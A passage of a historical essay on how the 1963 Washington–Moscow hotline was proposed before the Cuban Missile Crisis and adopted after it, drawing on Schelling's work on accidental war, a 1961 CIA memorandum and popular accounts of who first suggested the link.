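# The 1963 Washington–Moscow Hotline as a Proposal Prepared before a Crisis and Adopted after It

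## What the hotline was and how the two capitals communicated before it

The Washington–Moscow hotline is a direct communications link between the governments of the United States and Russia (the Soviet Union until 1991). It opened on 30 August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba that brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Their negotiators had signed a short agreement to build it, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in Geneva on 20 June. The two governments meant the link for "time of emergency", and each took responsibility for keeping its own end running and for getting messages promptly to its head of government. The original hotline was a teletype link that carried only text, which was printed at the Pentagon and in Moscow. It had one cable circuit and a spare radio circuit.

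The red telephone that most people picture on the president's desk was never part of the hotline. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) traces the image to popular culture, particularly two 1964 films, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, in which an American president telephones Moscow to warn that American bombers are on their way. Walter Mondale's presidential campaign used the phone in television advertisements in 1984, and Hillary Clinton's revived the idea in 2008. The Jimmy Carter library in Atlanta displays a red telephone with a placard that wrongly links it to the hotline, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, an online history of the cipher equipment.

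Telephone service between Washington and Moscow existed in 1962, but engineers could not offer a voice line that both governments could scramble without showing each other secret equipment. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history, gives this as one of two reasons the hotline was not a telephone. The second would have applied even with perfect scrambling, because a telephone call presses a leader to answer at once, perhaps badly, while a written message leaves time to think. Smithsonian Magazine's explanation, that the obstacle was technology, is therefore only partly right. A written message also gives translators a fixed text to work from.

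### How a message travelled before 1963

Before the hotline, messages between the two leaders went through embassies and commercial telegraph companies. The State Department had no direct line even to its own embassy in Moscow. According to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, a retelling of news from July 1962, the department sent most of its urgent traffic by commercial cable and radio and rarely used the telephone. An official explained at the time that anybody can listen in on a telephone call, but a cable can be sent in code.

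A message from the White House to the Kremlin passed through many people. Officials drafted a text and the president approved it. Clerks enciphered it so that only the embassy could read it, and a commercial carrier sent it to Moscow by cable or radio. The embassy deciphered it, translated it where necessary and delivered it to a Soviet official, who had to get it to the leader. A Soviet message sent through the American embassy took the same route in reverse. Foy Kohler, the American ambassador in 1962, later described a week in which his staff delivered, received, translated, encoded and dispatched a dozen major communications between the capitals. Mullins (2013), in *Embassy Moscow*, quotes that description and concludes that during the missile crisis the embassy worked mainly as a messenger and publicity office, with little say in policy.

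Each government could also send messages through the other country's ambassador. At six in the evening on 22 October 1962, Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, handed Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, a personal message from President John F. Kennedy to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Dobrynin's report of the meeting, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), went to Moscow in cipher. His embassy apparently depended on commercial telegraphy too. According to AwesomeStories' *The Secret Deal*, a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect one of his secret telegrams that month. The source is weak, but the account fits the State Department's own arrangements. A government could use every route at once for an important message. Kennedy's *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962) went by cable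 to the Moscow embassy for delivery to the "highest available Soviet official", while the State Department gave the same text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press.

A long letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy on 26 October 1962 was sent on to the White House about eleven and a half hours after it reached the American embassy in Moscow. A messenger brought it to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time. The embassy's telegram with the English translation, Khrushchev's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is marked 7 p.m., which was noon in Washington, so translating the letter and preparing the telegram took up to two and a quarter hours. Khrushchev's son Sergei wrote in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002) that technical problems held the telegram at Moscow's central telegraph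 office for at least six hours, and that the text began to arrive in Washington only after 6 p.m. A note on another copy, Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), gives 9:15 p.m. Washington time as the time when it went on to the White House.

About two hours of this went on work inside the Moscow embassy, though popular accounts round the total to twelve hours and describe it all as the time Washington needed to receive and decode the letter. The hotline's first teletypes ran at 66 words a minute, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, and at that speed a letter of 3,000 words (the usual figure for this one) takes about 45 minutes. If the commercial circuit was nearly as fast, most of the nine hours between the embassy's telegram and the letter's arrival at the White House went on waiting and handling. It is unclear how much of that time went on enciphering, the trouble at the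 telegraph office and deciphering. Sergei Khrushchev wrote about the telegraph fault forty years later and did not explain how he knew of it.

*How did the Washington-Moscow hotline come about?*, from the Russian outlet Gateway to Russia, gives six to 13 hours as the general range for sending and deciphering a message through diplomatic channels. Smithsonian Magazine gives up to 12 hours. The upper figures may well rest on this single letter, so it is safer to treat half a day as a bad case than as the normal one.

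Drafting could take longer than any of the later stages. Khrushchev's letter circulated among the members of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and he corrected it by hand before the courier left. Kennedy's reply is marked 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, almost 23 hours after the letter reached the White House. Argument and a second letter from Moscow caused that delay, which no cable could have shortened. A direct line could bypass the embassies and telegraph companies, but messages would still have to be drafted and translated. On the hotline, each side writes in its own language and the receiving side translates.

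### How a war might begin that neither side had planned

Whether a delay of half a day is dangerous depends on how a war might start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* traces the demand for direct communication to fears of accident, miscalculation and surprise attack. A surprise attack is a deliberate strike without warning, meant to destroy the other side's forces before they can respond. A hotline cannot stop a government that has decided on one. But the fear of surprise attack leads to most of the other dangers, because a government that expects one has to watch for it day and night, and people and machines on watch sometimes make mistakes. They may raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that is not taking place. A government that believes the alarm may turn to preemption, striking first because it thinks the other side is about to strike.

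Accidental war is war that begins because an accident, a false alarm or an unauthorised act leads a government to decide to attack. A warhead that explodes by mistake does not start a war unless someone takes it for an attack and orders a response. The time between the explosion and the order may be short, but an explanation from the other capital during that time could affect the decision.

Inadvertent war is war that neither government wanted at the outset but that both reach through misreading or escalation in a crisis. It can happen without a faulty radar or a disobedient officer. For example, one government might put its bombers on alert as a precaution, and the other might mistake this for preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert, with each side seeing its own actions as defensive.

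Writers often don't distinguish between accidental and inadvertent war. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, uses "inadvertent" for war that results from accident, misperception, miscalculation, misunderstanding or miscommunication. The narrower usage is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Better radar and stricter control over warheads make accidental war less likely, but they do little for two governments that misread each other's precautions. Communication can help with both problems, though not equally with every part of them. In a speech of June 1963, which Miller quotes, Kennedy said that a direct link could help each side avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". A faster line shortens the delays, but whether it resolves the misunderstandings depends on what the leaders write to each other and whether they believe what they read.

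Slow messages were nothing new, and for most diplomatic business they did no harm. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977) still assigns matters that are not time-critical to the State Department's normal channels and emergencies to the hotline. Long-range missiles made speed critical for some of that business. Crypto Museum says, loosely, that the world of those years was never more than 30 minutes from all-out nuclear war, and half an hour is about how long an intercontinental missile needs to fly between the two countries. A bomber takes many hours to make the same journey and, unlike a missile, can be called back. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took more than twenty times as long to reach the White House after arriving at the embassy as a missile would have taken to make the crossing.

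Suppose a radar station reports incoming missiles when there are none. The government has a few minutes to judge the report. It can check other instruments and consider whether an attack makes sense at that moment. Before 1963, it had no practical way to ask the other government, because the question and answer could easily take a day. Waiting was also risky, because if the attack was real, the government might lose any missiles and bombers within its reach. It therefore had to guess what the other side intended, and the guess was likely to be less accurate when relations were bad.

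Half an hour is very little time even with a direct teletype line, because someone still has to write and translate the message, and a frightened government has to decide whether to trust it. The line is more useful in the hours and days before any launch, when forces go on alert and each capital is trying to interpret the other's moves. It is also more useful after a single explosion or a stray aircraft that one side urgently needs to explain. In such cases, cutting a delay from half a day to less than an hour could make a difference.

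### A measure that limited no weapons

Through the 1950s and early 1960s, both governments presented disarmament plans to reduce the danger of nuclear war by limiting or abolishing weapons. Risk-reduction measures are more modest and aim to lower the chance of unwanted war without limiting either side's weapons. The American disarmament programme of September 1961, as FAS describes it, included several such measures, among them advance notice of military movements and observation posts at air bases and major transport centres. The hotline is perhaps the purest example, because it did not require either government to give up missiles or, as observation posts would, to admit foreign observers.

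The hotline left both arsenals as large on 31 August 1963 as they would have been without it. This made it easier to accept than disarmament, but it also limits what anyone can claim for it. On the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963) nevertheless called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament" and hoped that wider measures would follow. Miller counts it as the first arms control agreement between the two countries, which is fair if "arms control" covers any agreement that makes weapons less dangerous.

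The closeness of the two dates, October 1962 and August 1963, suggests a simple story in which a crisis exposed a fault and two shaken governments repaired it. But the record starts eight years before the crisis:

- **1954:** The Soviet Union proposes safeguards against surprise attack.
- **1958:** A Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack meets in Geneva.
- **1960:** Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, publishes an open letter to both leaders in favour of a direct line.
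- **April and July 1962:** First the United States and then the Soviet Union include better communication between heads of government in their disarmament proposals at Geneva.
- **October 1962:** The Cuban Missile Crisis.
- **12 December 1962:** The United States proposes a communications link that governments could adopt separately from other measures.
- **20 June 1963:** The two governments sign the agreement, and the line opens on 30 August.

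The idea for the line predated the crisis, but it is harder to say whether the earlier work did much to get it built. A teletype link is easy to think of, and two frightened governments might have arrived at one within weeks without that work. But the Americans were able to propose it again less than two months after the crisis, to a government that had already asked for something similar. The measure may also have required so little of either side that almost any occasion would have been enough for them to adopt it.

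## 1954–1960: The idea emerges from the study of accidental war

In the mid-1950s both governments worried more about a deliberate surprise attack than about accidental war. The Soviet Union made the first specific proposals for safeguards in 1954, according to FAS. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) quotes President Dwight Eisenhower telling reporters that year to multiply the effect of Pearl Harbor, an American defeat he attributed to surprise.

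The safeguards under discussion were ways to watch the other side's forces. In 1955 the Soviet government proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields, and Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air. An observer at an airfield might notice bombers loading for an attack, but the two leaders would still have no quick way to ask each other about it.

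A Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack met in Geneva in late 1958, at Western initiative, and recessed without an agreement. The usual explanation is that the two delegations had come to discuss different things. The Western experts wanted a technical study of the weapons that could carry out a surprise attack and the instruments that could detect one. The Soviet side wanted to include political measures, among them cuts in foreign forces in Europe and a Germany without nuclear weapons, and it distrusted inspection without them. FAS credits the conference with stimulating technical research, but diplomatically it left the two governments about where they had been in 1954.

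### How the bomber alert changed the problem

Wilson traces how the American Air Force, meanwhile, tried to protect against surprise attack by reacting faster. In September 1956 Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation funded by the Air Force, recommended getting bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm. In 1957 a panel advising the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence policy, called for an alert of 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base. By October 1957 General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, was putting up to a third of his bombers on 15-minute alert.

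A few minutes are not enough to check a warning properly, so bombers would sometimes take off on false alarms. Wohlstetter proposed the "fail-safe" procedure, in which the bombers flew to a fixed point and continued to their targets only if they received a special order. This protected the United States against its own false alarms, but not against a Soviet reaction if Moscow learned the bombers were on their way. When Power explained the procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, asked whether the Soviets, unsure if the flights were a real attack, might launch their own weapons.

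Soviet leaders were making the same point in public. Khrushchev told Hearst Newspapers in November 1957 that a bomber pilot might suffer a "mental blackout", mistake a slight signal for an order and start a war by chance. In April 1958 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, imagined a mistaken American launch coinciding with a Soviet alert. The two bomber fleets would sight each other over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that an attack had begun. Gromyko had propaganda reasons for saying this, and he relied on a news agency report that meteorites and birds on radar screens had already caused SAC to launch bombers. But the fear was more than propaganda, since Dulles raised much the same danger in private that month.

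Gromyko's example illustrates the value of a direct line. Each side would have seen exactly what was there, so better radar would not have helped. But commanders could still recall the bombers, so an explanation from the other capital might have stopped an attack, provided it did not take half a day to arrive.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, was on sabbatical in London that spring. A series of accidents involving crippled aircraft and stray bombs had started an argument in Parliament and the press about American bases in Britain, and Wilson thinks this probably encouraged him to take up the subject. His 1958 paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, describes two adversaries who both want peace but are increasingly tempted to attack, each fearing that the other will strike first.

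Commentators usually treat this work as game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Wilson disagrees, with some support from Schelling's later remarks. People most often applied the prisoner's dilemma to the nuclear standoff. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so war is almost inevitable. Schelling treated the standoff more like the models of national income he had worked on in the 1940s, as a system that can settle down again after a shock. If Wilson is right, this difference affects how useful a message line would be. It would do little for two players who will attack anyway, but it would be worth having in a system that can recover from shocks, because it could soften them.

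### Accidents, decisions and haste

Schelling (1960), then a Harvard professor, brought the problem to a wider public in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960. He complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a nuclear war might start. Anybody could imagine a meteor on a radar screen or a bomb falling out of an aeroplane, he wrote, but it was harder to explain how either would lead to a war.

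Schelling argued that an accident can lead to war only by triggering a decision to start one. Governments therefore need both to prevent accidents and to make a decision for war less likely after an accident happens. For this reason, Schelling treated accidental war as a problem of deterrence, like deliberate attack.

A government normally weighs starting a war against having no war at all. After an accident or an alarm, it may instead weigh starting a war against suffering a worse one if it hesitates, so attacking can look like the cautious choice.

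Schelling used no algebra in the article, but his reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let peace be a loss of zero. Let F be a government's loss in a war that it starts, S its loss in a war that the other side starts, and p the probability it assigns to the other side being about to attack. If it waits, its expected loss is p × S. If it strikes, it loses F for certain. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F/S. If F is 60 and S is 100, a government that thinks an attack 70 per cent likely will strike, although it would much prefer peace. If F and S are equal, striking first gains nothing, so even a very convincing false alarm gives the government no reason to do it.

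Adding missiles may therefore both deter a Soviet attack and encourage one. If the United States can do more damage in retaliation, the Soviet F rises and an attack becomes less attractive. If it can do more damage by striking first, the Soviet S rises and Soviet leaders need less evidence before they decide to strike. Each government also knows that the other is making this comparison, which raises p further, because Moscow may fear an American attack if it thinks Washington fears a Soviet one.

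### Time to wait and a way to explain

Schelling's main remedy was a retaliatory force that could survive an attack. A country can rely on warning, using radar and satellites to gain the few minutes it needs to launch. It can also put missiles underground or in submarines, or keep some bombers in the air, so that enough survive even without warning. A country that depends on warning may have to launch before it can check the alarm. Schelling remarked that the best electronics would not help if the person in charge was "too indecisive, or too wise" to act at the speed of a computer.

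A country whose forces can survive a first strike has time to find out what happened. Its opponent knows this and has less reason to fear a hasty launch. In the inequality, secure forces make being struck first less disastrous for the country that has them and striking first less rewarding for its opponent, so both need stronger evidence before they attack.

A weapons system can therefore have more accidents and still make war less likely. Schelling's example was airborne alert, which meant keeping some armed bombers constantly in the air. He accepted for the sake of argument that this led to more accidents than keeping them on the ground. But a country with bombers safely in the air has less need to act on the first ambiguous signal.

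This put him at odds with people who wanted disarmament because fewer weapons would mean fewer accidents. He argued that a small force that a single attack could destroy makes both its owner and the opponent nervous. Reliable command and communications also cost money. The argument is sound within its limits, but it suited people who already wanted to spend more on defence. Wilson finds that Wohlstetter and other strategists attached the idea of stability to plans for bases and targets that they had made years earlier.

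Extra time is most useful if a government can learn something while it waits. Schelling wanted each government to be able to reassure the other after an accident or mischief by a third country. It could say that an accident had happened, ask the other to hold still for a while, and make clear that it did not regard the event as an attack. This last assurance may matter most. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident in the United States, Soviet leaders would have far more to fear from an American government that blamed them than from the explosion itself. A message could lower p, while secure forces raise the level that p has to reach before anyone attacks.

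A government about to attack might send the same message. Schelling did not discuss this problem directly, but he did want reassurance to come with evidence. He cited a speech of 18 February 1960 in which Christian Herter, by then Secretary of State, suggested that in a major crisis observers might help verify that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. Herter also suggested exchanging information to prevent dangerous misunderstandings about events in outer space.

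Schelling had doubts about permanent observers, who might help an enemy target missiles or learn when the missiles were out of action. He preferred a group of inspectors on standby. In an emergency, a government that wanted to prove its good intentions could invite them to inspect whatever it chose, and they would report to their own capital. He thought this would be neither terribly expensive nor acutely difficult politically. That was optimistic after the failure at Geneva, but he was counting on governments to accept, in an emergency, inspections they would otherwise refuse.

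Schelling also saw that an alert is easier to start than to end. If both countries put their forces on extraordinary alert after an incident and then realise that neither wants war, whichever relaxes first gives the other a good opportunity to attack. If both stay on alert, tired crews and unusual movements make another false alarm more likely. The two governments therefore have to stand down together, in steps that each can check, which Schelling called "synchronized relaxation". He wanted "facilities for quick negotiation" for this purpose, and he thought it equally important to work out beforehand what schedule both sides might accept.

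If a war did begin by mistake, Schelling wanted governments to be able to stop it short of mutual destruction. To do this, they would have to keep some forces, and control over them, for hours or days, and be able to accept an enemy's surrender. He explained why a government must be able to send its own forces more than a single order to attack, but not how the two governments would communicate during the fighting.

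### The forecast of "crash disarmament"

Towards the end of the article, Schelling considered how serious arms control might come about. In 1960 he saw no desperation on either side, hardly any urgency and much attention to propaganda. He expected this to change if an accident, a false alarm or a misunderstanding brought both countries to the brink of war. He thought inertia and a lack of imagination about war helped keep the peace. After a crisis in which both sides had shown that they might attack, each could find that only a temporary state of alert was holding the other back, and they might be unable to return to the earlier calm.

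He called the agreement that might follow "crash disarmament", though it need not involve fewer weapons. He meant measures against surprise attack, improvised in a hurry and perhaps kept for good. He expected them to be more drastic than anything yet under discussion, but people would have to know of them already and have prepared them well enough to make them feasible. "When arms control is suddenly desired it may not be able to wait," he wrote, and he urged preparation "in ideas and material".

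The rest of Schelling's article suggests what to prepare, though he gave no list. A schedule for standing down would be hard for two frightened governments to invent in an afternoon. Inspectors need transport and a way to report home. A communications link needs both equipment, which engineers have to install, and agreement between the governments on who may use it.

The events of 1962 and 1963 followed roughly the order he had predicted, with a crisis first and an agreement eight months later. But the missile crisis began with a deliberate Soviet deployment, not an accident or a false alarm, and the hotline was a small measure where he had expected drastic ones. He had also assumed that a close call would destroy both governments' confidence in deterrence, but they continued to rely on it. The accuracy of his forecast doesn't settle whether early preparation helped to get the line built.

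### Who first proposed a line between the leaders

Schelling's "facilities for quick negotiation" could have been a cable, a telephone or a standing committee in Geneva, and he did not specify who would use them. The earliest proposal with a firm date for a line between the two leaders is Jess Gorkin's open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev in *Parade*, a magazine that millions of Americans received with their Sunday newspapers. It appeared on 20 March 1960, six months before Schelling's article, under the heading "RE: ACCIDENTAL WAR". This Day in Quotes, a blog on the origins of well-known phrases, quotes Gorkin asking for "a direct telephone line between you" and ending, "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" The blog is a secondary source and wrongly says that Kennedy and Khrushchev signed the 1963 agreement themselves, but it gives the letter's date, title and wording.

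Gorkin continued the campaign in further editorials, addressed to Kennedy and Richard Nixon as candidates in that year's presidential election. On 30 October 1960 he proposed that Washington and Moscow copy SAC's internal "hot line", its "red telephone" system. The legend of the red telephone therefore has a source older than the films of 1964.

Kennedy thanked him in a letter of 23 April 1963, two months before the agreement, and praised the campaign as an example of what a free press could do. The letter is good evidence that the White House knew about the campaign, but weaker evidence that anyone there acted because of it, since a president has little to lose by thanking the editor of a popular magazine.

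Popular accounts often give a novel some of the credit for the hotline. The British writer Peter George published *Red Alert* in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant, at first with the title *Two Hours to Doom*. In it, an American general tries to commit his country to all-out war because he thinks war is inevitable and the United States must take the initiative. The American and Soviet governments have to bargain at the last minute. According to Clavin's newspaper column *High-Stakes Hotline* (2025), Schelling credited the book with making the superpowers more aware of the benefit of direct communication.

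In 1960 Schelling called the book more thoughtful than any nonfiction available on how a war might start, and he thought the climax, with its last-minute bargaining, deserved particular attention. But he found the details of the bargaining less plausible than the rest of the book, and he did not go on to recommend a line between the leaders. The credit that Clavin reports may come from a later recollection. Clavin gives no date or source for it, and he wrongly describes the opening of the hotline as a call between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

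A rival claim dates the first proposal to 1958. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, write that Schelling and Gorkin approached American government circles that year with a proposal for a direct link. For their account of the hotline's origins, they cite a news agency's anniversary story, a 1986 book, a 2003 study and State Department records from 1961 to 1963, but no document from 1958. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, describe an origin in the 1950s as the conventional account and cite Simon and Simon for it, so their article adds no independent evidence.

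The claim could still be true. Schelling had been a consultant at RAND in the summer of 1957, and a private suggestion to an official might not appear in any published source. But his September 1960 article discusses the emergencies in which a link would be useful without mentioning one, which would be strange if he had spent two years urging the government to set one up. The 1958 date may come from *Red Alert* or *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, both published that year, but this is a guess.

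Simon and Simon write that in 1960 Gorkin raised the idea of a hotline with both Khrushchev and Kennedy, and that both expressed interest. If so, Khrushchev heard of it from an American editor about two years before either government put it in a disarmament proposal.

Gerard Smith also has a claim to having proposed the hotline first. He directed the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's office for long-range policy, from October 1957 to January 1961, and later led the American delegation at the strategic arms talks that began in 1969. According to popular histories, he proposed direct links between Washington and Moscow but met objections from others in the State Department, the military and the Kremlin. These histories don't usually date the proposal more precisely than his time as director, so it could have come before or after Gorkin's letter. A memorandum dated 1958 or 1959 would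 show that Smith came first. He was also better placed than an editor or a professor to present the idea to the officials who would have to approve it. The reported Kremlin objections are hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's interest in 1960, unless his officials were less keen than he was.

Schelling argued in 1960 that arms control should mean more than eliminating weapons. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and the political scientist Morton Halperin extended the term to any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for, which easily covers a communications link. The book came out too late to settle who first thought of the line, but it gave officials a reason to treat one as arms control. Schelling had written about such arrangements as a matter for two governments, but CIA analysts expected in 1961 that a direct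 link would make China suspicious and displease some of America's allies.

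## 1961–September 1962: Officials examine the proposal and leave it unused

The prediction about China and the allies comes from CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a secret memorandum by the agency's Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior analysts who wrote forecasts for the government's leaders. The Board finished it in April 1961, three months after Kennedy became president. The agency's catalogue dates it to 18 April. The scanned copy seems to read 16 April, but the last digit is probably misread, because an earlier draft catalogued under the same title is dated 17 April.

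The analysts considered a personal telephone line between Kennedy and Khrushchev, which someone they did not name had suggested as a way to prevent accidental war. They neither recommended the line nor advised against it, but they wrote more about its dangers than its uses.

### What a direct telephone might have prevented

The Board's clearest example was an American missile or bomber heading out of control toward the Soviet Union. The president might have time to tell Khrushchev before it arrived. The analysts thought Khrushchev would probably believe him, because opening an attack with a single weapon and a warning would make little sense. Soviet forces could then go on alert, which was much better than "pre-emption in panic".

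The line could also help a government explain its own alert. Suppose American radar gave an ambiguous warning and the president wanted his bombers in the air. In the draft, he would tell Khrushchev what had made the Americans suspicious and announce that they were taking precautions, including getting SAC's bombers airborne. He would not simply ask whether an attack was under way, because he could not rely on Khrushchev's answer. If Khrushchev had launched an attack, he might call it off, provided he could still recall it. If he had not, he would probably see the American take-offs as defensive, and he could put his own forces on alert.

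The cleverest idea in either version was that the Americans could protect themselves and tell Khrushchev why, without having to believe anything he told them. The draft listed this idea first, ahead of the escaped weapon. The Board moved it to second and weakened it. In the final version, a government going on alert could assure the other that its intent was defensive, but the assurance would usually be hard to believe because a deceiver could send the same message. The Board still thought that, if both sides wanted to avoid war, such a message might prevent further provocative steps and leave time for ordinary diplomacy.

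### Why the analysts doubted it

Either leader might be away when the other called. According to the draft, Khrushchev probably could not reach the Kremlin as easily when travelling as the president could reach the White House. The Board also raised the problems of keeping the line secure and interpreting between Russian and English. Even with both men on the line, a leader who had just heard that his forces had alarmed the other side would need time to find out what they had done, and until then he could only say that he meant no harm.

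According to the draft, a government that feared a surprise attack would heavily discount such assurances, because it would expect an attacker to offer the same ones.

The Board also pointed out that governments in a crisis often keep their final intentions vague so that the other side will not push too far. A leader with a telephone could demand a clarification that the other leader did not want to give, and this might cause more misunderstanding than it removed.

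That objection is partly right. An ambassador can ask the same awkward question, and a leader can refuse to answer it. But a leader can take a day to reply through an embassy without anybody reading much into the delay, while silence on a direct line would look like an answer. Miller has a related worry about hotlines in general, that a fast, clear exchange can remove the ambiguity that sometimes lets a leader back down without humiliation.

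The Board expected Khrushchev to like the proposal because it would add to his prestige and his country's. It also expected him to misuse the line. He might use it for political conversations, or call every time an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft flew near the Soviet Union or SAC held a large exercise, hoping that the Americans would cut back. According to the draft, stating the line's narrow purpose at the outset would only partly prevent this, and he might also use the proposal itself as leverage in disarmament talks. It would be hard to tell whether a call about a large bomber exercise was pressure or an honest inquiry, because a nervous government would want such an exercise explained.

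The final objections concerned other countries. Chinese leaders already resented Soviet dealings with the United States, and the analysts doubted that even Khrushchev and Mao Zedong had a direct line. West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and French President Charles de Gaulle might fear that Washington and Moscow would settle matters that belonged to NATO. De Gaulle might also dislike a line that marked two countries as greater powers than the rest.

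The draft suggested that the United States could answer the allies by consulting NATO beforehand and presenting the line as a standby arrangement for military emergencies, in keeping with its existing policy of secure control over nuclear weapons. It added that some allies would probably even favour the line. The Board left all of this out, for unknown reasons, so anyone who read only the final version learned of the allied problem but not of a way to deal with it.

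In the memorandum, the Board described a direct link as "a dramatic and unprecedented step" and thought its political significance might matter even more than its intended purpose. Even if a link was cheap and limited no weapons, the people who had to approve it could still see it as a large political gesture. This complicates the explanation that the hotline succeeded because it required so little.

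Several of the Board's objections applied mainly to speech, and neither version considers a teletype. A written message can wait for a leader who is away, and it is poorly suited to a rambling summit conversation. But a written assurance is no easier to believe than a spoken one, and a leader can bluff, threaten or complain just as well in writing. Miller says more generally that a dishonest government could use a hotline to spread false information, or to deceive and surprise its opponent.

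### A worked example of a credible message

The analysts thought Khrushchev would believe a warning about an escaped weapon but not a general promise of peace. The inequality drawn earlier from Schelling's 1960 article can show why, though the CIA memorandum contains no such calculation. In the same illustrative example as before, the loss from being struck first (S) is 100, the loss from striking first (F) is 60 and the probability of attack (p) is 0.7. The government strikes because waiting has an expected loss of 70, which is more than 60.

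Suppose a message arrives from the other capital before the order goes out. Let r be the chance that an attacker would send this message divided by the chance that an innocent government would send it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the earlier odds of an attack by r to get the odds after the message. The earlier odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. If an attacker is one tenth as likely as an innocent government to send the message, the odds fall to about 0.23 to 1, a probability of about 0.19.

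| r | Probability of attack after the message | Expected loss from waiting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.82 | 82 | Strike |
| 1 | 0.70 | 70 | Strike |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 54 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 19 | Wait |

When r is 1, an attacker and an innocent government are equally likely to send the message, so it shouldn't change the recipient's estimate of the chance of an attack, however quickly it arrives. This is roughly the draft's view of a bare assurance. If an attacker is more likely than an innocent government to send a soothing message, r is above 1 and the assurance should make the recipient think an attack is more likely.

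The warning about an escaped weapon has a low r because an attacker who sent it would give up surprise and put the other side on alert. The other side can also check part of the story, since its radar should show one weapon and not hundreds. This advantage might not last, because an attacker would have more reason to imitate a certain kind of message if governments came to trust it.

Even a good message can fail if a government is frightened enough. At a p of 0.95, the odds of attack are 19 to 1. A message with an r of 0.1 lowers them to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.66. This is still above the government's threshold of 0.6, so it strikes.

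The draft's idea of announcing an alert can work without lowering p. If getting the bombers into the air reduces S from 100 to 80, the expected loss from waiting at a p of 0.7 is 56, which is less than 60, so the government is better off waiting. The take-offs could raise p in the other capital, and the telephone call is meant to prevent that. The call can succeed only if the other government thinks an attacker would be less likely to make it.

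### The reported task force and its opponents

Popular histories suggest that the proposal went further in 1961 than an intelligence memorandum. Parks (2023) writes in *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* that a presidential task force recommended a hotline, but neither the military nor the State Department approved. The source is a short anniversary post for a publisher of reference material, and it cites no document for this claim.

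*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* says the same two institutions objected, reportedly because they disliked the president talking to the Russians behind their backs. But it connects the objections with Gorkin's open letter of 1960 and does not mention a task force. In the popular story about Gerard Smith's proposal, the State Department and the military also object. These could be separate episodes, or a single episode that writers have attached to different people and years.

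Schelling is the most likely connection between the task force and the hotline. Early in 1961 he was advising the Kennedy administration, and he reportedly headed a committee on the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or surprise. He had also begun to worry about how two governments would end a nuclear war. In a passage that Miller quotes, Schelling wrote that facilities for quick communication between leaders "may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them". The committee's subject fits Parks's description, and recommending a communications link would have been consistent with Schelling's views. Still, it is an inference that his committee was the task force, and its recommendation remains unconfirmed.

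The official record does not settle the matter. *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published selection of its diplomatic papers, has a supplement on arms control. The State Department's *List of Documents* for that supplement has more than a hundred entries from January 1961 to mid-March 1962, mostly on nuclear tests and disarmament talks. None mentions a hotline, a Schelling committee or a task force on communications. The closest in subject is a conversation of 21 February 1961 on the safety and stability of nuclear weapons, in which Wohlstetter took part.

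This is only weak evidence against the story, since the editors left out some papers and the one-line descriptions could omit relevant details. In December 1961, for example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the Secretary of Defense their comments on a proposed disarmament programme. The document runs to 23 pages with its attachments and could contain a military objection to a direct link.

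A State Department objection is plausible, because a line between leaders would bypass the department. Miller notes that the hotline does this by design and can temporarily cut off most of the government and the military from the leaders' discussions. In the spring of 1961, the department was already trying to keep track of the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, who made appointments with officials all over the government. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the department asked the White House on 20 May to have officials supply a record of any discussion with him, and offered to send Russian speakers to the meetings.

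But the department did not want to stop those meetings. Kohler, then an assistant secretary in Washington, pointed out that Americans in Moscow had been gaining more direct contact with Soviet officials, and he did not want to give the Soviet government an excuse to end it. His colleagues seem to have wanted to know what people were saying, rather than to prevent direct talks. If the same concern lay behind their reported dislike of a hotline, a teletype would have suited them better than a telephone because it prints every word.

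### A subject for study inside a plan for total disarmament

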